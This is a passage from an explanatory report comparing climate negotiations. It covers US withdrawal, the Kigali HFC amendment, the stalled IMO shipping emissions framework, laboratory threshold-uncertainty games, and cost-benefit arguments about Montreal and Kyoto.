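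The withdrawals would change American emissions little by themselves, since the Agreement never obliged the country to meet its target, and domestic policy matters more. According to Último Segundo, American policy changes have raised UNEP's projection of world emissions by about 0.9 billion tonnes in 2030 and 1.5 billion in 2035. The administration has ordered coal plants to stay open and ended tax credits for wind and solar projects. American emissions grew by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's. Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the American pledge and net-zero target adds 0.06 to 0.07°C of warming by 2100. This is small for the world's second-largest emitter because policies elsewhere determine most of the total.

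The American objection has also changed in kind. George W. Bush complained about the exemption for developing countries and doubted the size of the danger, but he accepted that humans had raised the level of greenhouse gases. Trump has called climate change a hoax. His Environmental Protection Agency has reversed its own finding that greenhouse gases endanger health, and his government had UNEP print a statement that it does not agree with the report's "analysis or conclusions". The government still complains about unfair burdens, and it is not clear whether that complaint or the denial matters more in Washington. As long as the government denies the danger, a fairer division of the cuts would not be enough to bring the United States back.

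## Two narrower climate measures: refrigerant gases and shipping

Governments have also tried to cut greenhouse gases one industry at a time, outside the annual climate conferences. In 2016 they agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the gases that replaced CFCs in much of the world's cooling equipment. In April 2025 a majority approved a fuel standard and an emissions charge for ships, but governments have since twice postponed adopting them. The same IPCC reports describe the danger in both cases, so the different outcomes must come mainly from the remedies or the politics around them.

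### Four timetables for HFCs

HFCs contain no chlorine and do not damage the ozone layer, but many of them warm the climate hundreds or thousands of times as much as the same weight of CO2 over a century. In 2009, Micronesia and Mauritius proposed bringing them under the Montreal Protocol, according to The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026). India, China and the Gulf states objected for years that these gases belonged under the climate convention, which set no binding limits on those countries. Negotiators won them over partly by giving countries different dates and starting levels.

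| Group | Starting level (average HFC use, plus a share of the country's HCFC baseline) | First limit | Final cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most industrialised countries | 2011–2013, plus 15 per cent | 10 per cent cut from 2019 | 85 per cent from 2036 |
| Russia, Belarus and three Central Asian states | 2011–2013, plus 25 per cent | 5 per cent cut from 2020 | 85 per cent from 2036 |
| China, Brazil and most other developing countries | 2020–2022, plus 65 per cent | Freeze from 2024 | 80 per cent from 2045 |
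| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states | 2024–2026, plus 65 per cent | Freeze from 2028 | 85 per cent from 2047 |

The extra share exists because countries still giving up HCFCs, the first CFC replacements, would need HFCs as a temporary substitute. It also makes the early limits loose. India and the Gulf states could also raise their later allowances by using more HFCs between 2024 and 2026. The Kigali delegates set dates for how much longer poorer countries could wait, which the 1992 climate convention had left open.

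The Ozone Secretariat projects that without the amendment, annual HFC emissions would have grown from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. It estimates that the amendment will avoid 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100. The UN-backed scientific assessment gives a range of 0.3 to 0.5°C for 2100. Both estimates assume that there would otherwise be no HFC controls. The European Union had begun its own phase-down in 2015, so the amendment itself probably avoids somewhat less warming than these estimates.

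Almost every member has met its first limit, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). China introduced HFC quotas in 2024, and its environment ministry says total use since then has been 759 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent below the treaty limit (Legal Daily, 2026). Such a large margin so soon suggests that the limit was well above what China needed. Reported emissions of one by-product, HFC-23, are also lower than atmospheric measurements imply, and governments discussed the discrepancy at their November meeting in Kigali, according to KT Press.

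### Substitutes and their owners

Many refrigerators already used isobutane, a cheap hydrocarbon that no company could patent. In a fact sheet, UNEP counted hundreds of millions of refrigerators running on hydrocarbons and expected more than 10 million cars to use a low-warming gas by the end of 2017. The gas for cars, HFO-1234yf, was new. Honeywell and DuPont had developed it, and DuPont's share passed to Chemours, a company DuPont spun off in 2015.

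HFO-1234yf cost roughly ten times as much per kilogram as the HFC it replaced, but a car's air conditioner holds only about half a kilogram. If the difference is 50 dollars a kilogram, the new gas adds 25 dollars to the price of a car. Assuming all the old gas would eventually have leaked, the change avoids the equivalent of about 0.7 tonnes of CO2, at about 35 dollars a tonne. Room air conditioners were harder to switch. Most manufacturers turned to R-32, which is also an HFC but has about a third of the warming effect of the mixture it replaces. Because a few uses had no good alternative, delegates chose to phase HFCs down rather than out.

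American manufacturers supported the amendment for much the same reason that DuPont came to accept the end of CFCs. Honeywell and Chemours held many of the patents on the new gases and had built plants to make them, while Chinese factories were selling the old HFCs cheaply. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restricted HFCs in 2015 under an older law, Mexichem and Arkema, producers without those patents, sued. Honeywell and Chemours joined the case to defend the agency, but a court struck down much of the rule in 2017.

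Makers of air conditioners supported ratification for their own reasons. They preferred one national rule to a different one in each state, and they worried about exports, since from 2033 members of the treaty may not trade HFCs with non-members. A 2018 industry study forecast 33,000 extra American manufacturing jobs by 2027 if the country ratified. The firms behind the study had an interest in a high number, but the forecast shows which argument they thought would persuade senators.

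The treaty's deadlines also influenced research. Durwood Zaelke, head of the Institute for Governance & Sustainable Development, which campaigns for such measures, said in Mint's *Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026) that binding schedules gave manufacturers a reason to invest in substitutes. Parson found the same pattern with CFCs.

### The Senate vote of 2022

On 21 September 2022 the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment by 69 votes to 27, five more than it needed. Twenty-one Republicans voted in favour. Kigali came close to meeting the Byrd-Hagel resolution's demand for limits on developing countries in the same period, since China's limits began only five years after the American ones. The manufacturers also gave assurances that the treaty would not harm the economy.

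Before the final vote, senators declared by 96 to 0 that China is not a developing country, and told the administration to seek a change in China's status under the treaty. They had voted on almost the same grievance in 1997, by almost the same count. This time, however, they did not make American membership depend on the outcome.

They also had less at stake because Congress had already ordered the same 85 per cent cut by 2036 in a law that President Trump signed in December 2020 as part of a large spending bill. The law's leading Senate sponsors came from Louisiana, where companies make the new gases, and Delaware, where Chemours has its headquarters. By 2022 American firms had to make the cuts whether or not the Senate approved the amendment, and approval mainly protected their exports.

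The retreat since 2025 has been partial. In autumn 2025 the EPA, citing cost, proposed looser limits and later deadlines for supermarkets, cold stores and some other users. The equipment makers' association objected that prices would rise, because the change would sustain demand for HFCs while the 2020 law continued to shrink the supply. That law remains in force and does not depend on the finding about greenhouse gases and health that the EPA has reversed. Trump's January 2026 order to leave more than 60 international bodies did not include the Montreal Protocol.

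### A fuel standard and a charge for ships

International shipping produces nearly 3 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions, mostly at sea, and governments leave it out of their national totals. Kyoto's negotiators referred the problem to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping. An owner can register a ship in almost any country, so limits on rich countries' ships alone would mainly lead owners to register elsewhere. The IMO therefore applies its rules to all ships alike, so delegates could not copy Kigali's four timetables and planned to help poorer countries with money instead.

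In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved the Net-Zero Framework, a set of draft amendments to the main treaty on pollution from ships. It covers ships above 5,000 gross tonnage, which emit 85 per cent of the sector's CO2, according to IMO (2025). Its fuel standard limits the greenhouse gases released per unit of energy, from the fuel's production to its use on board. The IMO puts the current average at 93.3 grams of CO2 equivalent per megajoule.

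Each ship has two targets, which tighten every year. Emissions below the stricter target are free. A ship pays 100 dollars a tonne for emissions between the two targets and 380 dollars a tonne for emissions above the looser one, as the shipowners' association BIMCO (2025) explains. The table applies percentages from the UNEP Copenhagen Climate Centre (2025) to a ship that keeps burning average fuel.

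| Year | Looser target | Stricter target | Charge per 100 tonnes emitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | −4 per cent | −17 per cent | 4 × $380 + 13 × $100 = $2,820 |
| 2030 | −8 per cent | −21 per cent | 8 × $380 + 13 × $100 = $4,340 |
| 2035 | −30 per cent | −43 per cent | 30 × $380 + 13 × $100 = $12,700 |

Delegates fixed the two prices only until 2030, so the last row assumes that they stay the same.

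Whether a shipowner would rather pay or switch depends on the price of clean fuel. In October 2026, ordinary fuel oil in Singapore cost 22.78 dollars per gigajoule and sustainable methanol 48.47, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (2026). Average fuel causes 93.3 kilograms of emissions per gigajoule. If methanol caused none, switching would cost about 275 dollars per tonne avoided. If methanol caused 19 kilograms per gigajoule, the most the IMO allows for a near-zero fuel, switching would cost about 345 dollars per tonne.

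Both figures lie between the two prices, so an owner saves money by switching fuel to avoid the 380-dollar charge but loses money by switching to avoid the 100-dollar one. In 2028 the higher charge applies to 4 tonnes in every 100. Ships with ordinary engines cannot burn methanol, though their owners could buy credits from cleaner ships. Evelyne Williams and Trevor Sutton of Columbia University conclude in *Practical Gaps in the International Maritime Organization's Net-Zero Framework* (2025) that paying the charges would be the cheapest option for most conventional ships until at least 2031.

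The charges would go into a fund, which Williams and Sutton expect to collect 11 to 13 billion dollars a year. It would reward ships that use the cleanest fuels and help developing countries, especially small island states. The fund is partly a side payment, but a less certain one than the ozone fund offered. Delegates had not decided how to divide the money between clean fuel rewards and help for developing countries, and the IMO has little experience handling climate finance.

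### Approval, threats and two postponements

*Industry Voices Disappointment and Concern* (Schuler, 2025) reports that 63 countries voted for the framework in April 2025 and 16 oil producers voted against it. The United States had walked out of the talks, and several Pacific island states abstained because they wanted a levy on every tonne of emissions. Supporters had won four fifths of the votes, not counting abstentions. They needed two thirds of the votes from the parties to the treaty annex on air pollution to adopt the rules that October.

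The American government spent the months between the two meetings trying to change that. In August four cabinet members called the framework a "global carbon tax" that would benefit China, and warned other governments that Washington would "not hesitate to retaliate" (Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*). Their statement did not dispute the climate science. In October the administration threatened countries that voted in favour with visa restrictions, sanctions, port fees and closed ports, which could hurt any state with a large merchant fleet.

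The two-thirds vote did not take place. On 17 October Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year. The motion needed only a simple majority and passed by 57 to 49. Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) counts 21 abstentions. China, which had voted for the framework in April, supported the delay, and Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea abstained, according to Marine Link. S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025) also lists India and Panama among the countries that changed sides.

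Threats were probably not the only cause. An approval vote does not bind governments, so some may have supported the text in April while expecting to bargain later. Still, fuel prices and the science had hardly changed in six months. The biggest change was in what governments risked by offending Washington. The United States threatened countries that wanted to join, whereas the ozone treaty's trade limits penalised those that stayed out.

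In May 2026 the State Department announced that its coalition had forced the IMO to negotiate on alternatives without a charge, and called this a "total collapse" in support for the original (Pigott (2026), in *U.S. Coalition Fractures Support For The IMO Global Carbon Tax*). It was right about the negotiations but overstated the collapse. Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026) reports that University College London researchers who followed a working group in November found that most of the states that spoke still backed the approved design. But the same talks produced new objections, and Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reports that several delegations argued that the air pollution annex cannot require payments at all.

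The committee met in London from 30 November to 4 December and spent the day reserved for the adoption vote on ordinary business. European and Pacific governments wanted to keep a mandatory charge, while Saudi Arabia proposed that shipowners invest directly in projects that cut emissions. Delegates postponed the choice to 2027, and the rules could now take effect in 2029, two years late, according to the Associated Press story in WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). If governments prefer a weaker text, they would have to approve it in April and adopt it in October, Agence France-Presse reported in Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*. The original text is still formally available, but in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, Schuler (2026) thinks governments are increasingly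 unlikely to adopt it unchanged. Tuvalu's transport minister said his country might go to the International Court of Justice.

### Cost, gainers and blockers

The lowest available cost figure for cutting HFCs is about 2 dollars per tonne of CO2 equivalent. The Multilateral Fund has approved 174.5 million dollars for first-stage plans in 91 developing countries. UNEP expects these plans to avoid more than 78 million tonnes, according to KT Press' *Rwanda PM* (2026). The figure excludes what companies and customers pay themselves.

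| | Kigali Amendment | IMO framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per tonne avoided | About $2 from the fund, about $35 for cars | About $275–345 with sustainable methanol |
| Likely gainers | Patent holders, makers of new equipment | Producers of clean fuel, owners of clean ships, states that the fund pays |
| Likely losers | Makers of the old gases, some buyers of cooling equipment | Oil exporters, owners of older ships, importers on remote routes |
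| Who could block adoption | Any determined group of countries, since delegates decided by consensus | A simple majority, by postponing; just over a third of the votes cast, at adoption |
| Who could block it afterwards | Nobody, once 20 countries had ratified | A third of the parties, or parties with half the world's tonnage, by objecting |

Free riding explains little of the shipping case. A ship that calls at Rotterdam or Singapore would have to comply whatever its flag, so a country would gain little by staying outside. Governments were arguing about who would pay. Williams and Sutton cite an analysis of more than 500 voyages under the European Union's own carbon price, in which carriers passed on the full cost in nearly 90 per cent of cases. They expect the same on routes with little competition, many of which serve small islands. So some of the states the fund was meant to help would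 also pay more for imports, and whether they gained overall would depend on how the money was divided, which governments had not agreed on.

*US Threatens Visa Curbs, Sanctions For Nations That Back IMO Emissions Plan* (Shakil and Baertlein, 2025) reports that large container lines wanted a global rule, while some of the biggest tanker owners had "grave concerns". No large American industry held the patents on the remedy, as Honeywell and Chemours had on the replacements for HFCs. The United States exports oil and liquefied natural gas (LNG), and its cabinet members complained that the framework would rule out LNG. They were probably wrong, at least for the first years, because Williams and Sutton expect LNG to be the cheapest way to comply until the mid-2030s. That forecast may be out of date, since LNG cost a quarter more than fuel oil in October 2026.

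Russia and the Gulf delegations say they accept the principle of cutting shipping emissions but object to the economic effects, according to The Straits Times' *Moment of truth for maritime industry at London meet*. Their public disagreement is only about the remedy.

### Limits of the comparison

The two measures differ in too many ways to conclude that the price per tonne decided both outcomes. HFCs and shipping each account for roughly 2 to 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases, but governments had to agree on very different sums. The ozone fund's 174.5 million dollars covers several years of plans in 91 countries, while the shipping fund would collect more than sixty times as much in a single year. A government might accept a small transfer and refuse a large one even at the same cost per tonne.

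The institutions also had different histories. By 2016 the ozone treaty was nearly thirty years old and its fund had operated for about 25, so Kigali extended a system that its members trusted. The IMO would be collecting climate money for the first time, though it can impose strict rules on shipping. In October 2016, the same month as Kigali, its members confirmed that ships must use fuel with far less sulphur from 2020, which raised costs across the industry. That rule involved no fund or charge, and it reduced pollution that people in port cities breathe.

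Timing is the hardest difference to allow for. Delegates adopted the Kigali Amendment when Barack Obama was president, and the Senate approved it under Joe Biden. The IMO vote came under Donald Trump, who rejects the hazard and was willing to threaten other governments over the vote. Trump's signature on the 2020 HFC law suggests that a cheap remedy owned by American companies can become law even under such a president. But that law was part of a spending bill, and in his first term he never sent the Kigali Amendment to the Senate.

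## Laboratory negotiations over a known or uncertain threshold

The Kigali and shipping talks differed in cost, institutions and timing, so nobody can tell from them what difference firmer science would have made. In a laboratory, economists can change one feature of a negotiation and hold the rest constant. Players represent countries and earn small sums of real money.

Most of these games have a threshold, a level of emissions or warming beyond which damage jumps sharply. The polar ice sheets may have one, but scientists can place it only within a wide range. Experimenters can tell players that crossing a threshold brings disaster, then vary whether players know how much they would lose or where the threshold lies. These two kinds of uncertainty have very different effects.

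### The chip game

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student received a €20 reserve, which could not be spent during the game, and €11 that could buy up to twenty poker chips, ten at 10 cents and ten at €1. The chips represented emissions cuts, the cheap ones through ordinary measures and the expensive ones through removing CO2 from the air, though the instructions never mentioned climate.

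Each chip paid 5 cents to every member of the group, regardless of who bought it. If the group bought too few chips to reach the threshold, each member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a group total and pledged to buy a number of chips. Everyone saw these proposals and pledges, but they were not binding. All ten students then bought their chips simultaneously.

In the basic version, the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Groups bought 151 on average, and eight out of ten avoided the loss. In a second version, they knew the threshold but not the size of the loss. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports that cooperation held up there as well. In a third version, they knew the size of the loss, but the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a spinning wheel determined it after they had bought their chips. These groups bought 77 chips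 on average. Nine of the ten were certain to suffer the loss, and the tenth had a 7 per cent chance of avoiding it.

### Why the last chip matters

If the threshold is 150 and every player buys 15 chips, ten cheap and five expensive, for a total of €6, each ends the game with €32.50. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1, but she loses the 5 cents it would have paid her and another €15 because the group misses the threshold. If she holds back all fifteen, she saves €6 and loses €15.75. Her contribution decides whether the group reaches the threshold, so free riding leaves her worse off.

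Buying nothing is also stable, since one player cannot reach 150 alone, and it leaves each player with €16. The players therefore only have to settle on the better of two outcomes, and talking beforehand helps them do so. Game theorists call this a coordination game, and it remains one when the size of the damage is uncertain. If the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, a player who held back all her chips would still save €6 and lose at least €10.75.

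When the threshold is uncertain, it can lie anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Once the group has passed 100, each additional chip lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each player. Each chip also pays every player 5 cents regardless of the threshold, so the buyer gets back 20 cents on a chip that cost her €1. The ten players together get back €2, so the group would do best to buy all 200 chips and end with €30 each. But each player would rather have the others buy them, as in the ten-country example, where a cut cost 4 units and returned 1.

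By the same calculation, scientists would have to narrow the threshold to a range at most 15.8 chips wide for an expensive chip to repay its buyer, since €15 divided by the width of the range, plus 5 cents, must come to at least €1. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested the prediction with three further ranges, all centred on 150. The third column of the table shows what an expensive chip returns to its buyer when it can affect the outcome.

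| Threshold (chips) | Width of range | Return on a €1 chip | Average bought by group | Groups' chance of avoiding the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | €15.05 | 151 | 8 of 10 groups avoided it | 98 per cent |
| 145–155 | 10 | €1.55 | 154 | 4 groups certain, 6 with a 30–80 per cent chance | 80 per cent |
| 140–160 | 20 | €0.80 | 117 | None | 55 per cent |
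| 135–165 | 30 | €0.55 | 113 | None | 46 per cent |
| 100–200 | 100 | €0.20 | 77 | 1 group with a 7 per cent chance | 18 per cent |

Widening the range of possible thresholds from 10 chips to 20 was enough to end cooperation. Groups facing a threshold between 140 and 160 bought, on average, 23 chips fewer than the lowest possible threshold of 140. Each row of the table covers only ten groups, but cooperation broke down where the theory predicted.

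The 15.8-chip figure depends on the prices in this game, so it doesn't imply that science must locate a threshold to within some fixed percentage. If the loss were €150 instead of €15, the same calculation would allow a range of 158 chips, and buying would be worthwhile even under the widest uncertainty in the table. A wider spread of possible damage makes little difference as long as the average stays the same, but a finding that raises the average could matter a great deal.

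### Knowing that a threshold exists

The IPCC's wording grew much firmer about whether humans are warming the planet than about where a dangerous threshold lies. The nearest laboratory equivalent to this change is the difference between players who face an uncertain threshold and players who face none. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, also ran the game without the €15 loss, so chips brought only their steady 5 cents.

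| Game | Average proposal for the group | Total pledged | Total bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 116 | 106 | 49 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200 | 166 | 158 | 77 |
| Threshold of 150 | 152 | 147 | 151 |

The theory predicts no purchases in either of the first two games, but people in such experiments usually contribute something. The threat of a sudden loss raised purchases from 49 chips to 77, still short of the lowest possible threshold. Only a quarter of the students facing an uncertain threshold bought any expensive chips, and 2 in 100 bought them all. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that negotiators gained something by writing "dangerous" climate change into the 1992 convention. They liken the modest cuts under Kyoto to the cheap chips.

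The proposals and pledges show that a group can agree on a goal and still miss it. With an uncertain threshold, groups proposed 166 chips, pledged 158 and bought 77. When the researchers asked these students why they had pledged as they did, 66 per cent said they had wanted to encourage the others to contribute, and 24 per cent said they had wanted to signal their own intentions or build trust. With a known threshold, 71 per cent said they had wanted to signal their intentions or build trust. The pledges were informative only when the students had a reason to keep them.

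The Paris Agreement resembles this only in part. The students pledged nearly everything they proposed and then bought half of it. Governments agreed to a temperature limit but pledged far less than it requires, and those low pledges account for most of the shortfall. One likely reason is that governments have to explain their pledges at home and report on them for years, while the students were anonymous and played for real only once.

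### When nobody knows the odds

Students who watch a wheel pick a threshold between 100 and 200 know that every number is equally likely, but climate negotiators don't know the odds. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2011) compared known and unknown odds in a longer game. Six players received €40 each and chose in each of ten rounds whether to pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account ended below the threshold, each player lost 90 per cent of their remaining money.

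Every group that knew the threshold was €120 reached it. The other groups faced an uncertain threshold between €0 and €240. Some knew the odds of each amount, which were either equal across the range or highest in the middle. For others, the researchers made the odds unknowable, even to themselves. In one version they asked a student to spread 50 balls over a grid without explaining why, sent the student out of the room, and used the resulting pattern as the odds. Groups contributed least, and most erratically, when they did not know the odds. Under every kind of uncertainty, groups did better when their members offered a fair share early.

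Groups in the repeated game also came closer to the best possible result than those in the chip game. When the threshold was equally likely to fall anywhere from €0 to €240, groups contributed about €101, which gave them roughly a 42 per cent chance of success. That is close to the best a group could do, because players who have given away most of their money have little left to protect. Much of the failure in this version comes from the width of the range rather than free riding, whereas students in the chip game bought fewer than half of the 200 chips that would have been best for them.

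### Warnings that arrive late

Scientists may be able to locate a threshold more precisely as the world approaches it, for example from signs that an ice sheet or ocean current is recovering more slowly from disturbances. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether such a warning can rescue a group that started with wide uncertainty. At the University of Western Australia, 240 people played the ten-round game in groups of six, with $40 each. Before round 6, some groups unexpectedly learned that the threshold's possible range had narrowed.

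| What groups knew | Average total paid | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of $120 throughout | $119 | 90 per cent |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 42 per cent |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | $109 | 38 per cent |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | $124 | 61 per cent |

The wide warning had little effect. After the narrow one, groups paid significantly more in the second half of the game than groups that had no warning. Their chance of success rose from 42 to 61 per cent, but with only ten groups in each version, the increase was not statistically significant.

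Those percentages understate the change in behaviour, because the warning also removed the low thresholds that a group might have met by luck. A group that paid $101 had a 42 per cent chance of avoiding disaster under the original range. The same payment would have given it a 24 per cent chance with a range of $84–156 and no chance with $108–132. Groups with the narrow warning could still have made themselves safe by paying $22 each instead of $20, but only two of the ten did. The others aimed for the middle of the range, which left about an even chance of disaster.

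A warning may also reveal that the threshold is closer than everyone thought. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, the same three researchers tested such warnings on 750 online volunteers in groups of five. Each version of the game had 25 groups, more than in the earlier work, and each player had 40 tokens. A low threshold of 100 tokens, half the group's total, loosely represented the 2°C limit, and a high threshold of 150 represented 1.5°C.

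All the groups that knew of the low threshold from the start reached it, but only 64 per cent reached the high one when they knew it exactly. When the high threshold was uncertain, between 100 and 200, 28 per cent of groups paid in 150. Other groups began with a range of 50 to 150 and learned halfway that the true range was 135 to 165, or 145 to 155. They raised their payments sharply, but only 28 and 36 per cent of them reached 150, which was not a statistically reliable improvement over the groups facing the 100 to 200 range. The warning did help them reach the old target of 100. All of them reached it, compared with 80 per cent of groups that had no warning.

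The failures with a known high threshold are the most surprising result, and the payoffs offer an explanation. If all five players pay 30 tokens and the group succeeds, each keeps 10. If a player pays 30 and the group fails, she keeps 1. If she pays nothing and the group fails, she keeps 4. Treating the game as a single decision, she should pay only if she thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that the others will pay their share. With the low threshold, the corresponding amounts are 20, 2 and 4 tokens, and a one-in-nine chance is enough. The players know the threshold in both cases, but the more expensive remedy requires three times as much confidence in the others.

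Players can avoid better information when they have to pay for it. Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026), in *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, simulated a population whose members could pay to learn the threshold and tended to copy whoever was doing well. Groups were more successful when information was cheap and less successful when it was expensive. When buyers shared what they had learned, groups began to cooperate at lower levels of risk, which is a point in favour of a body like the IPCC that publishes its findings for everyone. False information reduced success, most of all when it came from the best-connected members. These results count for less than the experiments because the researchers chose the rules that the simulated players followed.

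### From players to governments

Taken at face value, the experiments suggest that sharper agreement on the danger would, to some extent, have produced stronger commitments. Players who knew they faced a disaster did somewhat more than players who did not, and players who also knew the threshold often did enough to avoid it. Knowing the threshold is probably out of reach for climate. Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate by Rockström and others that the polar ice sheets tipped in the past at a CO2 concentration somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million, and the atmosphere is already within that range. According to Climate Central, an American climate research and news organisation, Barrett has said that uncertainty about the threshold would have to fall almost to zero and never can.

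Governments might not respond to even a precisely known threshold as the students did, because the students bore the loss within the hour. At the 5 per cent discount rate used earlier, a €15 loss 80 years away counts for about 30 cents today, while holding back all fifteen chips saves €5.25 after subtracting the 5 cents that each chip would have returned. A government that discounted the future at this rate would leave the contributions to others.

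The students were also equal, and each one's chips could decide the result. Only the largest emitters could have that effect on a climate threshold. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* gives the examples of China and the United States, each of which would have reason to cut emissions if it trusted enough other countries to do the same. Panama's cuts would almost never be decisive. Inequality creates another difficulty, which Hurlstone and colleagues illustrate with an older experiment. For the first three of ten rounds, a computer made three of the six players pay the maximum and let the other three pay nothing. The players knew the threshold, but those who started the remaining rounds richer kept paying much less, and many groups failed. Groups did far better when players could make pledges, because the richer ones pledged to make up the difference.

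No player in these games had voters to answer to, or an industry that would lose business if the group succeeded. Every student was better off at €32.50 than at €16, so none had a reason to prefer failure. An oil exporter might prefer failure, because the cuts themselves destroy part of its income. If so, it does not face a coordination game, whatever it knows about the threshold. Students may also be more or less cooperative than diplomats, and the experiments cannot show which.

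The ozone treaty is the best test outside the laboratory, because governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs without knowing any threshold. By the arithmetic of the chip game, they should have had the same result as the groups whose threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips.

That calculation also depends on the price of a chip and the penalty for withholding one. Even under the widest range, an expensive chip returned 20 cents to its buyer, so it would have paid for itself had it cost 20 cents instead of €1. At the original price, a fine of 80 cents for each chip held back would have had the same effect. Substitutes made it cheaper to give up CFCs, and the limits on trade with non-members worked like the fine. Barrett and Dannenberg advise negotiators to put less effort into agreeing on a collective target and more into enforcement, and offer the Montreal trade restrictions as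 their example. They give less weight to the price of the substitutes.

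## Why climate commitments stayed weak: four explanations

Barrett and Dannenberg attribute the weakness of climate treaties to poor enforcement. Other scholars blame the cost of cutting emissions, opposition from industries that would lose by it, or doubts about the danger that persisted after the IPCC's reports. Poor enforcement, cost and industrial opposition are obstacles to agreement on the remedy, while lingering doubt would mean that agreement on the danger was never as firm as the IPCC's approved summaries suggest. It is impossible to tell from the climate conferences alone which explanation is right, because all four predict weak commitments there. The negotiations on ozone, HFCs and shipping are more informative because governments reached different results.

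### Costs and benefits

Sunstein argued in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the United States largely decided the fate of both treaties by weighing what each would bring Americans against what it would cost them. He used estimates from the time without vouching for them, because his claim was about how the bargain looked to the people making it. The table gives his figures in billions of dollars (1985 dollars for the American estimates on Montreal, 1990 dollars for Kyoto).

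| Who gains or loses, and who complies | Benefits | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, for the United States, all members complying | 3,575 | 21 | +3,554 |
| Montreal, for the United States, acting alone | 1,373 | 21 | +1,352 |
| Montreal, for the world, 1987–2060 | 1,131 | 235 | +896 |
| Kyoto, for the United States, all members complying | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto, for the United States, acting alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |
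| Kyoto, for the world | 96 | 338 | −242 |

The United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if it had acted alone. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) expected ozone loss to kill more than five million Americans through skin cancer by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 if countries halved their CFC use. A treaty was still worth having because other countries' emissions were growing. The agency expected half the ozone layer to disappear by 2100 without controls, 49 per cent if only the United States acted, and 1.2 per cent under the Protocol.

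The estimated benefits for the United States are three times those for the whole world because the two estimates use different assumptions. The EPA counted deaths up to 2165 and discounted the future at a low rate, whereas the Canadian study behind the world figures stopped at 2060 and counted about 333,500 deaths. Under either set of assumptions, the benefits are several times the costs.

For Kyoto, Sunstein relied on estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. They put the cost to the United States at 325 billion dollars if industrialised countries traded allowances with one another, 91 billion with worldwide trading, and 852 billion with no trading. They estimated the worldwide damage from climate change at about 4 trillion dollars, but expected Kyoto to avoid only 0.03°C of warming by 2100, so the treaty's benefits were small. On these estimates, the United States was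 like the doubting country in the ten-country example, which loses even when every country cuts. Sunstein thought complying might not have been worthwhile for the United States even if its compliance had guaranteed that of all the other parties.

His account also explains why Britain and the United States switched roles, without assuming that either government changed its general attitude to the environment. Britain resisted controls on CFCs, which ICI exported, but championed Kyoto in 1997, when its emissions were already 5 per cent below their 1990 level.

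Daniel Magraw, who worked for the American government from 1992 to 2001 and later led the Center for International Environmental Law, thinks such cost-benefit calculations are close to meaningless for climate. In *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, he points out that nobody can attach a reliable probability or price to the collapse of an ocean current, and that the result depends heavily on how much one discounts losses a century away. He adds that Kyoto was meant as a first step. Developing countries had refused to accept targets until the rich ones showed that they would cut emissions, so part of Kyoto's benefit lay in any later treaties it made possible. Sunstein had deliberately left that possible benefit out of his analysis.

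In *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Peter Orszag, then director of the Congressional Budget Office, and his colleague Terry Dinan accept that perceived costs and benefits matter. But they find the damage figures misleading because analysts had converted the chance of a catastrophe into a small, certain loss. A 2 per cent chance of losing a quarter of the world's income, for example, counts as a loss of half a per cent. By contrast, people who insure their houses willingly pay more than the average loss to avoid a ruinous one.

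They also doubt Sunstein's remedy. He suggested bringing China into a worldwide trading scheme by giving it enough allowances to cover its expected growth. The United States would then receive fewer allowances and have to buy the rest, partly from China, so the change that made the treaty more attractive to China would make it less attractive to the United States.

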